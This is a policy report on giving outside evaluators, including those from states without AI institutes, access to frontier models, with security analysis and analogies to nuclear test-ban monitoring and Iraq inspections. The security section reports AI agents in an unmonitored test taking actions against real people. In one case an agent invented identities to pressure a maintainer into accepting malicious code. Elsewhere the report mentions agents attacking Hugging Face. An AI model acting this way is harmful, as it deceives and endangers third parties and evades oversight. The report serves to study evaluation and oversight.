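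OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Two of the four also published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Team and time | Task | Publication |
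|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Unclear | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
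| METR | OpenAI | Unclear | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Unclear |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Will report to OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Unclear | Analysing models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

OpenAI's terms are the stricter of the two. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and chooses which of its staff they can speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

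The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the arrangement falls short of the pledge but thought the partners credible and the work valuable. He quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, which would help a foreign government understand the limits of the evidence.

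Access inside the company matters because some dangers arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that problem began much earlier in development. Other risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Evaluators with a legal right to test only finished models would miss both kinds of risk.

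These evaluators are all in the United States or Britain. METR is in Berkeley, SecureBio in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Transluce and Goodfire in San Francisco, and Apollo in London. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it free access and tokens. Goodfire is a venture-backed company in which Anthropic has invested, and Apollo sells a monitoring product. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the developer or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

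Such rules address a company's influence over its evaluators. They don't help a Brazilian government worried about American influence, since nearly all the evaluators are American and the developers chose them all.

### Reserving places for excluded states

Developers could reserve some of these places for evaluators whom excluded states nominate. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have twelve members in total, so reserving one place in six would make room for two nominees. Nominees could come through the International Network, which already includes Kenya, and join an existing team under that team's rules on secrecy and redaction. They would gain experience very hard to get outside the companies, and could tell their governments whether they agreed with the published report.

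OpenAI's power to approve team members would have to be narrowed, for example to a right to reject a nominee on stated security grounds. Otherwise the company would still be choosing its evaluators. Nominees would also need to know what they could tell their own governments beyond the public report, and developers would probably insist that they share nothing more.

An order like June's would end access for evaluators in the reserved places. The June order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a Kenyan evaluator in San Francisco would have lost access the same evening as one in Nairobi. The reserved places therefore need an exemption from the home state, which may be easier to get for two vetted individuals than for a whole foreign agency.

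### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 participants, many by video, to agree a declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports Canada's list, which has only six of the states but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil-society groups. Canada said it was still updating its list.

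The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols and results. If they do both, this could be the most useful part of the text for the 150 or so governments with no institute, which rely on what others publish.

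The promise on access is much weaker. Developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Existing arrangements are voluntary, so a developer could claim to comply without changing anything. The text doesn't specify who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, or mention access before release. No government promises not to block testing.

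Although the US treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the most important absences from the signatories are the United States, China, Google and Meta, which had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Two of the leading American developers have therefore made a promise that their government could overrule. The EU, which has the strongest legal power over those developers, had no official representative among the participants, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

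The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). Britain wants to make AI a top priority of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to the same article. The G20 would be a better place to seek a promise from home states because it includes the United States and China.

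### What states could trade for access

A large market is the easiest form of bargaining power to use. The EU can attach conditions to sales because few developers want to lose its customers. India, with its many ChatGPT users, could probably do the same, but most other countries could not do so alone.

A state that can offer land, electricity and permits for data centres could require testing rights as a condition of the building permit. Its bargaining position is strongest before it signs, while the company still wants something from it. Later the company can't easily move the buildings, but adding new conditions then may scare off the next investor. Hosting a data centre also doesn't give the state access to the model, because the company controls that access and still answers to its home state.

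A few excluded states are important to the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies essential materials, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Cutting off supplies over access to a model would hurt these states' own companies first, and Washington has a say over exports of ASML's machines because they contain American parts. These states are more likely to succeed with a trade. Washington wants their help in keeping advanced chip technology from China, and it would give up little by promising in return not to block their institutes.

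A small state without these assets has much less to offer developers. It can run safety tests in languages they can't test well themselves, or sign a purchase contract for its civil service, but neither is likely to get it access to an unreleased model. Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers acting individually can't write binding treaties that constrain frontier developers, though they can build the practical mechanisms around such agreements.

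A bloc could do more than a single state. The members of the East African Community, for example, could adopt the same procurement clause and accept the same tests, which would offer developers a larger market in return for a single evaluation. But a developer could try to break up the bloc by offering one member a data centre, so members would have to agree in advance not to negotiate separately.

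### Would developers withhold their products?

The main objection to mandatory access is that developers would stay away from countries that require it. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed several AI features there until the following spring. Those disputes concerned other rules, mainly on data and competition, but they show that companies will keep products out of a large market, at least for a while.

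Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that companies can tolerate giving outside evaluators access. A company that gives six outsiders offices and internal documents can't easily claim that testing one model through an interface would drive it out of a market. The companies have fought hardest over publication. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. A law that let companies block publication of trade secrets but not of embarrassing findings would address much of that concern.

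The objection is strongest for small markets. Suppose a developer earns $3 million a year in profit from each of ten states, and a pre-release evaluation costs it $4 million in staff time and delay. If only one state demands an evaluation, the developer loses $1 million by staying in that market, so it may leave. If all ten demand separate evaluations, it loses $10 million by staying. If all ten accept a single evaluation, it spends $4 million to keep $30 million. Even if the risk of a leak added another $10 million to the cost, staying would still be profitable. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why small states should avoid making separate demands.

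Developers might also stay in a market but provide less there than elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that, because a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the paperwork, it can cheaply give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which would make the code a worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it.

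If the model is the same everywhere, a European evaluation of its abilities would be just as informative in Lagos. Excluded states could therefore gain a lot from Article 92 of the EU AI Act without passing their own laws, provided the Commission published or shared its results. For most small states, pressing the Commission to do that and to appoint some of their experts looks safer than passing a national access law that might deprive their hospitals and schools of a useful product.

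## What would wider access cost in security, and how can the cost be cut?

A Kenyan evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, or a Brazilian institute with a login to an unreleased model, would give thieves another target and add another place where mistakes could happen. The added risk depends on what each evaluator receives. Each evaluator could contribute to four kinds of loss, which arise at different levels of access, and a protection against one may not prevent another.

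### Four losses and where they arise

The theft of a model's weights is the most serious loss, because anyone with a copy can run the model indefinitely, remove its refusals and ignore every ban. Weights can be stolen from an evaluator only if it holds a copy or can read them directly, which Charnock and colleagues place at Level 3, their deepest level of access. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper that Google supported, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and poor protection. Shallower access still carries risks, since the log-probabilities that evaluators get at Level 2 can reveal a model's size and some design details.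 Even a paying customer can train an imitation on a model's answers, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing in 2025.

Misuse of a safeguards-off version is possible even at Level 1. A dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a real cyber attack, but in the best documented case nobody at the institute meant any harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test that compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left the internet open so that the agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

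The behaviour began on Saturday 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and staff noticed it only on Tuesday 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within an hour of its first alert and has found no real-world harm. An institute with twenty employees, two of them responsible for security, might have taken longer to notice.

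Hazardous test results can leak at every level of access, including the public interface. A successful test leaves dangerous material in its logs, such as a working attack program, a prompt that defeats the developer's filters, or usable advice on growing a pathogen. Deeper access makes the logs more valuable to a thief, because evaluators who can fine-tune the model and study its filters learn how to get round them. A second team needs the same logs to re-analyse the results, so the risk exists even with states that never ask to use the model.

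Evaluators who spy have more to gain at Levels 2 and 3, where they learn how a company trains, tests and protects its models. Charnock and colleagues add that people who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Spies can target evaluators at any level, because an attack can begin with a stolen password. In August 2025 thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier, Salesloft, and used them to take large amounts of its customers' data. An institute with logins to several developers would be a similar target.

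Developers can learn secrets from evaluators too. A government's biological test questions show what its weapons experts worry about, and a developer could read them if they are sent through its own interface. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts but left government evaluators out of their study, so their account of threats doesn't cover the kind of espionage that probably worries a developer's home state most.

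### What ten institutes would add

Suppose each institute has a 2% chance each year of a serious breach, in which an outsider gets whatever the institute holds, and that breaches at different institutes are independent. With ten institutes, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). With two, it is about 4%. Over five years, the chances rise to about 64% with ten institutes and 18% with two.

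The 2% is invented. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents, so nobody has the data for a good estimate. The other assumptions matter as well:

- **Equal skill.** If two experienced institutes each had a 1% chance and eight new ones each had 5%, the chance of at least one breach would be about 35%.
- **Independence.** If all ten used the same login system and every breach came through it, the chance of any breach would fall to 2%, but all ten would lose their material at once.
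- **No targeting.** A spy agency would look for the weakest institute, which would make the real figure worse.

The calculation also treats every breach as equally bad. Developers can change that by limiting what each institute holds:

| Arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Chance that a breach exposes hazardous material |
|---|---|---|
| Two institutes hold it all year | 4% | 4% |
| Ten institutes hold it all year | 18% | 18% |
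| Ten institutes, of which two hold it all year | 18% | 4% |
| Ten institutes each hold it for eight weeks a year | 18% | 3% |

Here "hazardous material" means working logins to model versions with safeguards turned off, and the dangerous parts of test logs. In the third arrangement, eight institutes could still test public models and re-analyse logs with the dangerous parts removed, but they would have to trust the other two about the worst dangers. If those two were the British and American institutes, excluded states would gain little.

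The last arrangement is better for them. Each institute gets a turn at direct testing and then gives up the material. The 3% figure assumes that the institute deletes its files, that the developer closes the account, and that a thief can't break in early and wait for the next test.

### Remote access, supervised rooms and split tasks

With remote access, the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators send it work through an interface, which can allow some analyses of its internal workings. Someone who breaks into the institute then can't steal the weights, but could still steal the results from its computers or use an evaluator's password to run the version without safeguards until someone notices. The developer can also see the tests.

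Most of the remedies are ordinary. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to each person's task, and records of who did what. After its July incident, AISI decided that staff must justify internet access for each test. It is also building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. In October it published an update on its changes and the remaining work. New institutes can adopt the same rules cheaply, but they will need someone on duty whenever an agent is running, including at weekends.

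A supervised room at the developer's site protects more. Evaluators work on company machines, with escorts and background checks, and take out only what both sides have agreed on. Logs and logins stay in the building, so a break-in at the institute yields little. But evaluators still remember what they learn, and the company can watch them work and see what they suspect. Each visit also takes up company staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate burden, and a small institute has to pay for travel and get visas.

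Testers can also split a hazardous task so that nobody holds all of it. For example, three institutes could each test whether a model helps with one stage of making a pathogen. If each institute has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of all three being breached in the same year is 8 in a million. A spy agency that wanted the whole protocol would attack all three, so the real chance is higher.

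Splitting also weakens the check, because none of the three institutes could judge the danger alone. A model might also help with every stage separately but fail to combine them. A government that distrusts the other two institutes would again have to take others' word, so splitting suits institutes that already trust one another.

### How secure enclaves work

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding the model from the tester and the tests from the developer. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how the British institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried one in 2024:

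1. Each side supplied a fake version of its secret asset, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real one.
2. Both sides read the code and approved it.
3. The chip used a key built into its hardware to sign a record of the software it was running. An outside service checked the signature, a step called attestation.
4. Each side sent its real asset to the enclave through an encrypted channel.
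5. The enclave ran the approved code, sent the results to the agreed recipient, erased what was left and shut down.

The trial used the small public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the British tests. Writing and approving the test took most of the 28 minutes, even with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took under two hours and that Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the dataset. The researcher could see the model's architecture. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a secret computation, but it was far too small to show that one would work for a frontier model.

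In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its proprietary models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's institute and AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested the model on unpublished prompts. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. Google had previously protected outside testers' prompts through contracts and a policy of not logging them, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Singapore, which has no frontier developer, has therefore tested a closed American model without having to rely on such promises.

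"Frontier-class" is a generous description, because Flash-Lite is a small model that Google had released the year before. Losing its weights would have harmed Google much less than losing the weights of an unreleased model.

### What enclaves leave exposed

Enclaves protect the weights and the tests, but they do much less to stop an evaluator from leaking or misusing a dangerous answer. The two sides can agree that the enclave will release only a score. Evaluators then can't tell whether the model refused, made a mistake or found a way to cheat, and nobody can re-analyse the run.

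Large models are harder to protect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an auditor may not learn enough about a model that runs on many chips from the output of an enclave on one. Trask and colleagues add that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Long agent tests would bring further problems. A run of The Last Ones, for example, would need the simulated network inside the enclave or connected to it, which neither trial attempted.

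The developer also has to approve the code, so an enclave doesn't give anyone the right to run a test. Even the best-designed enclave depends on whoever makes its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips could withstand well-resourced states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with security features built into chips.

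Relying on American companies is awkward for a government that distrusts Washington. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the attestation services in the 2024 trial, and Google's own cloud hosted the 2026 one. Trask and colleagues say anyone could run the attestation service, and that a sound enclave doesn't require trust in the cloud provider. A state could therefore ask to run the checks itself, but the chip and its built-in key would still come from an American company.

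### How Norway helped check warheads without seeing them

Nuclear disarmament poses a similar problem. An inspector wants proof that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner must not reveal the design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain could not simply show a warhead to inspectors from a country without them.

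In 2007 Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began working on this in the UK–Norway Initiative. Their scientists designed a device called an information barrier, which measured the radiation from a closed container, compared it with an agreed standard, and showed only a green or a red light. In a 2009 exercise the two countries swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the state dismantling a weapon and the British playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A cobalt source stood in for the nuclear material.

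Unlike most enclave users, the Norwegians had helped design the device, which gave them a reason to trust its green light. Developers could give excluded states a similar reason by inviting their engineers to help write the enclave software, try to break it, and run the attestation service. PySyft, the software behind both trials, is open source, so the engineers could start without permission. Developers would benefit too, because a tester who had tried and failed to break an enclave would find it harder to dismiss the results.

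The precedent is limited because the initiative ran exercises and did not verify the dismantling of a real warhead. An information barrier can also be used to check only one narrow question that both sides agreed on beforehand. That is enough to confirm a published claim, such as that Mythos finishes The Last Ones at least three times in ten, but an evaluator looking for unexpected dangers needs to read what the model did and then try different tests.

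### How spying damaged the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It uncovered a great deal, including much of a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having, but it had little staff or equipment of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, and it relied on national intelligence agencies for leads and technology.

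In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had for several years used UN weapons inspections as cover to eavesdrop on Iraq's military, without the inspection commission's knowledge. The commission had itself intercepted Iraqi communications to find out what Iraq was hiding, which made the boundary between inspection and spying hard to see. The reports made Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies more credible. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the commission never went back. Spying was only one cause, since Iraq had obstructed inspections for years, but it weakened support for the commission on the Security Council, which replaced it with a new body in December 1999. The new body employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted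 intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

The spying in Iraq served a powerful member of the inspecting side, and the same could happen in AI evaluation. Excluded states have as much reason to ask what the large institutes do with what they learn as developers may have to fear a newcomer from a small state. The UK AISI shares work on cyber defence with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. This makes sense when a model finds a software flaw that hospitals need to fix, but spies can also use that flaw.

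Blix's rule can't apply unchanged, because a national institute exists to inform its government. But an institute could promise to report newly found software flaws to the software's maker before any intelligence agency sees them, and to keep staff seconded from those agencies off its evaluation teams. Developers should apply the same terms to every institute, including the British and American ones, or newcomers will see the rules as directed at them.

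### Is any widening too risky?

Some losses can't be undone, and a thief has to breach only the least secure institute. New institutes will probably be worse at security than the UK AISI, whose safeguards failed in July. A government that has just heard of a jailbreak, as Washington apparently had in June, can reasonably say that this is the wrong time to add testers.

The usual reply is that these models already reach many customers, contractors and staff. Suppose each of the roughly 150 organisations in Anthropic's Glasswing programme had the same 2% chance of a breach each year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one breach in a year would already be about 95%, and adding ten evaluation institutes would raise it to about 96%. A contractor that worked on Anthropic's models left a folder of training guidance open to the public. Developers are not perfectly safe either,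 since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from the company's own tests.

The comparison shows that Anthropic accepted a large number of users, but a breach at one of them may do less damage than a breach at an evaluator. A bank that checks its own code with Mythos needs neither a version that will discuss pathogens nor a library of working jailbreaks, while an evaluator may need both. Charnock and colleagues infer from companies' voluntary use of outside testers that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak evidence for admitting new institutes, since the companies chose those testers themselves.

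The security objection is strongest against giving anyone a copy of the weights, which none of the arrangements described here requires. It is also strong against wider access to tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, because a leaked protocol could cause deaths anywhere and nobody could fix the problem afterwards. Supervised rooms that admit very few people seem right for these tests.

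The reply is stronger for cyber tests, because many companies already have access to powerful hacking models, developers can revoke a stolen login, and software makers can fix flaws exposed by a leaked log. Giving perhaps ten institutes temporary remote access, with restricted internet and someone monitoring every run, would probably add little to the risk developers have already accepted.

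## How does the nuclear test-ban system give every member the same data?

Even if ten institutes could test restricted models directly, most governments would still depend on what others chose to tell them. Governments that wanted to ban nuclear tests faced a similar problem in the 1990s. A few had the satellites, sensors and spies to detect a secret test, and the rest would have had to rely on their reports. To address this, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty created the CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna that runs a worldwide network of sensors and gives every signatory the same data and analysis free of charge.

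Governments adopted the treaty in 1996, but it has not taken effect because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states have ratified, but that nine of the 44 have not. Those nine include the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. A preparatory commission already runs the sensors and the data centre, but the CTBTO can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

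### One signal's path through Vienna

At 10:38 UTC on 22 June 2020, a small tremor shook Xinjiang, in north-west China. The CTBTO's bulletin gave it a magnitude of 3.87 and listed 19 arrivals of the tremor's fastest waves at the organisation's stations (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*).

The full network will have 337 facilities, and the CTBTO had certified 307 of them by February 2026. The plan includes 170 seismic stations, 11 that detect underwater sound, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactivity. Sixteen laboratories support them. *Philippines Calls on States to Uphold Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a statement from November 2025, gives the number of host countries as 89.

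The 50 primary seismic stations send their recordings continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna by satellite, mobile, internet or land links, and the data arrive within seconds. Digital signatures would reveal any tampering in transit. To detect sudden rises in the signal, software at the centre divides the signal's average strength over a short window by its average over a long one, and logs the arrival of a seismic wave when the ratio passes a set level.

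Some stations are arrays of many sensors, which can pick out weaker signals. In theory, sixteen sensors together can detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single sensor can detect, though the real gain is smaller. The software then searches the globe for a place and time that would explain the signals recorded at several stations.

CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives the schedule for what happens next. Applied to the Xinjiang tremor, it looks like this:

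| Time after the event | For the tremor of 22 June | What members can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11:38 | First automatic list, from primary seismic and underwater stations |
| 4 hours | 14:38 | Second list, adding auxiliary seismic stations and airborne sound |
| 6 hours | 16:38 | Third list, adding late data |
| Within 2 days | By 24 June | Bulletin reviewed by human analysts |
| Days or weeks | Only if radioactivity escaped | Air samples, with a reviewed report about three days after collection |

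Kitov estimates that analysts develop only about 60% of the events in the reviewed bulletin from the third automatic list. They build the rest by other methods, including searches from scratch.

Seismic and sound waves can show that something exploded, but they can't reliably show whether the explosion was nuclear. To confirm that it was, the centre needs to detect radioactive particles or gas, which may take weeks to drift to a station. Analysts then use weather data to trace the air back towards its possible sources, because the sample itself doesn't show where the material came from.

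Authorised users in each country, usually at a national data centre, collect all this through a secure account. The centre is often an existing earthquake institute or radiation agency. Users can then compare the CTBTO's figures with those from other sources. The US Geological Survey, for example, gave what appears to be the same tremor a magnitude of 4.1 and a depth of 10 kilometres, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. The CTBTO's bulletin put the depth at zero. Nuclear tests are not carried out 10 kilometres underground, so the difference could help distinguish a test from an earthquake, but depth is hard to measure for small events.

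### Why states make the final judgement

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires the data centre to give states "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all its data, raw or processed. The centre also supplies its own products, but final judgements about the nature of any event remain the states' responsibility. The CTBTO already extends this access to states that have signed but not ratified, and its *Membership Benefits* calls the data the property of the signatories. India, which has neither signed nor ratified, has no right to the data.

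Leaving the verdict to states makes sense partly because the sensors often can't settle whether a nuclear test took place. A government may also have satellite images or intercepted messages that it won't share with the staff in Vienna. An accusation of nuclear testing can lead to sanctions or worse, so powerful states would probably not have agreed to let a technical staff rule against them. The staff also depend on facilities in the states they might have to accuse. In 2021 the United States hosted 39 certified facilities and Russia 32, more than any other countries.

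Raw data without a verdict may be of little use to a state that has no seismologists, but the protocol offers some help, free of charge. The centre screens out events that look natural or industrial, and gives each event a number showing how well it meets the screening criteria. A state can also have the centre automatically apply the state's own criteria to any bulletin, or ask for an in-depth expert study of an event.

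AI evaluation mostly does not separate data from judgement in this way. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, gives the centre's scores and interpretation but not the underlying records, which a foreign ministry would need to apply its own criteria.

### Who can actually use the data

The CTBTO counts more than 100 national data centres and tsunami warning centres connected to its network, compared with 187 signatories. The number of data centres alone may be lower. It is unclear how many signatories have accounts or how many people log in regularly, and some accounts may belong to officials who have since retired.

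In 2022 the organisation launched an initiative to narrow this gap. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes its work, which includes:

- helping states to open accounts and designate a national data centre
- installing equipment in the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states
- training staff to analyse the data

Technicians have installed equipment in Myanmar, Algeria and Honduras, among other places. Two courses in Vienna in 2024 trained people from a total of 22 countries, including Ethiopia, Guatemala, Niger and Yemen. The EU and Monaco have contributed money. CTBTO says the courses strengthened technical skills, but gives no evidence of what participants can now do without help. A better measure would be how many of the new centres can reproduce Vienna's analysis of a known event.

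Many national data centres belong to institutes that watch for earthquakes every day, which keeps their staff in practice even though nuclear tests are very rare. In 2015 Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, admitted that test monitoring was not a priority for developing countries, and promoted other uses of the data, such as tsunami warnings. SciDev.Net's *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015) also quotes Gérard Rambolamanana, who ran a laboratory in Madagascar, as saying that the country's science had made a "big jump" as a result of the two stations it has hosted since 2001. Regular language and bias tests could keep AI evaluators in Nairobi or Chennai in practice in the same way.

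### When Russian stations went silent

On 8 August 2019 a nuclear power source exploded at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killing at least five people. Three seismic stations and one sound station in the CTBTO's network detected the explosion.

Two days later, Russian air-sampling stations at Dubna and Kirov, among the nearest to the accident, stopped sending data. Their operators reported a technical failure. By 13 August two more stations, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, had stopped too.

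The EU told the commission's technical working group it was concerned that several radionuclide stations had stopped functioning since 8 August, and asked "the operator" for information. It could do little more because each host country owns and operates its own stations, although the CTBTO sets them up and helps to maintain them. The stations later resumed transmission. Four unrelated faults within days of a nuclear accident seem unlikely, but no public evidence proves that Russia switched the stations off.

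The gap in the air samples harmed the system less than it might seem. The seismic waves had already reached the network, so Russia could not hide that an explosion had happened. The gap was also obvious at once, because the centre monitors every station and reports whether it is working. Other governments knew which data were missing, from where and since when, and could draw their own conclusions.

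They get no such information when CAISSI publishes nothing about an American model.

### Did China test a bomb in June 2020?

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under-secretary of state, accused China at a disarmament conference in Geneva of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves. China called the claim groundless and a pretext for new American tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) notes that DiNanno mentioned this just before making his accusation.

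The same day, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analyses hadn't changed that. He also said the network can detect tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026), which is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 UTC at Lop Nur, China's old test site, about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* identifies the station as PS23, part of the CTBTO's network. The public American case therefore rested on data that every signatory had a right to.

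Floyd then issued another statement, this time about that exact minute. The stations had recorded "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and nobody could assess their cause with confidence from these data alone, according to CTBTO (2026). The locations he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, though weak signals are hard to locate precisely.

Floyd's statements are compatible, because an event can be too small to show the characteristics of a nuclear test. But a minister who saw only the 6 February statement could easily have thought the CTBTO had refuted the accusation. Floyd made clear on 17 February that the organisation's data could not settle the matter.

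Independent seismologists at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a signal and reached a similar position. The waves that compress rock were strong compared with those that shear it, which can point to an explosion. But natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. Liang quotes NORSAR's conclusion of 19 February that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. According to CSIS, satellite images were no more conclusive.

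The size of the possible bomb is just as uncertain. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, NORSAR's head of seismology, Ben Dando, estimates that a nuclear test of that magnitude would have a yield of perhaps tens of tonnes. Decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in an underground cavity, could hide a much larger one. Liang cites a 2012 American study that found a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a signal that looked like 20 tonnes could have come from a bomb of 400 to 800 tonnes. In salt the factor has reached 70, but China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock.

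Yeaw wouldn't tell NPR whether Washington had other intelligence. If it did, its confidence may have been justified, but other governments had no way to know.

Kitov found that the reviewed bulletin listed only one event in the region for the days around 22 June, the larger tremor at 10:38. It left out both small events at 9:18, as expected, since Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete there only above about magnitude 4. A state that relied on the bulletins would have found neither of them, while one that opened the raw recordings could look for the signal itself.

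Kitov also reprocessed three days of recordings. He took 76 known events in the region as templates and had a computer search the stations' data for waves of similar shape. This method can lower the detection threshold by about a factor of ten. The search produced 30 events, most of which he attributed to mines and other industry because of the time of day they occurred. Analysts would still have to review the events, and he did not identify any as the alleged test. He could do this nearly six years later because the CTBTO had kept the original recordings.

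For tests below 500 tonnes, the shared data can show governments that the public case for an accusation is weak, but not whether the accusation is true. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its own detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Unless it shares what it learns, other states may find the next accusation even harder to check. In August Norway (2026) told the CTBTO's members that they must be able to assess such allegations rigorously.

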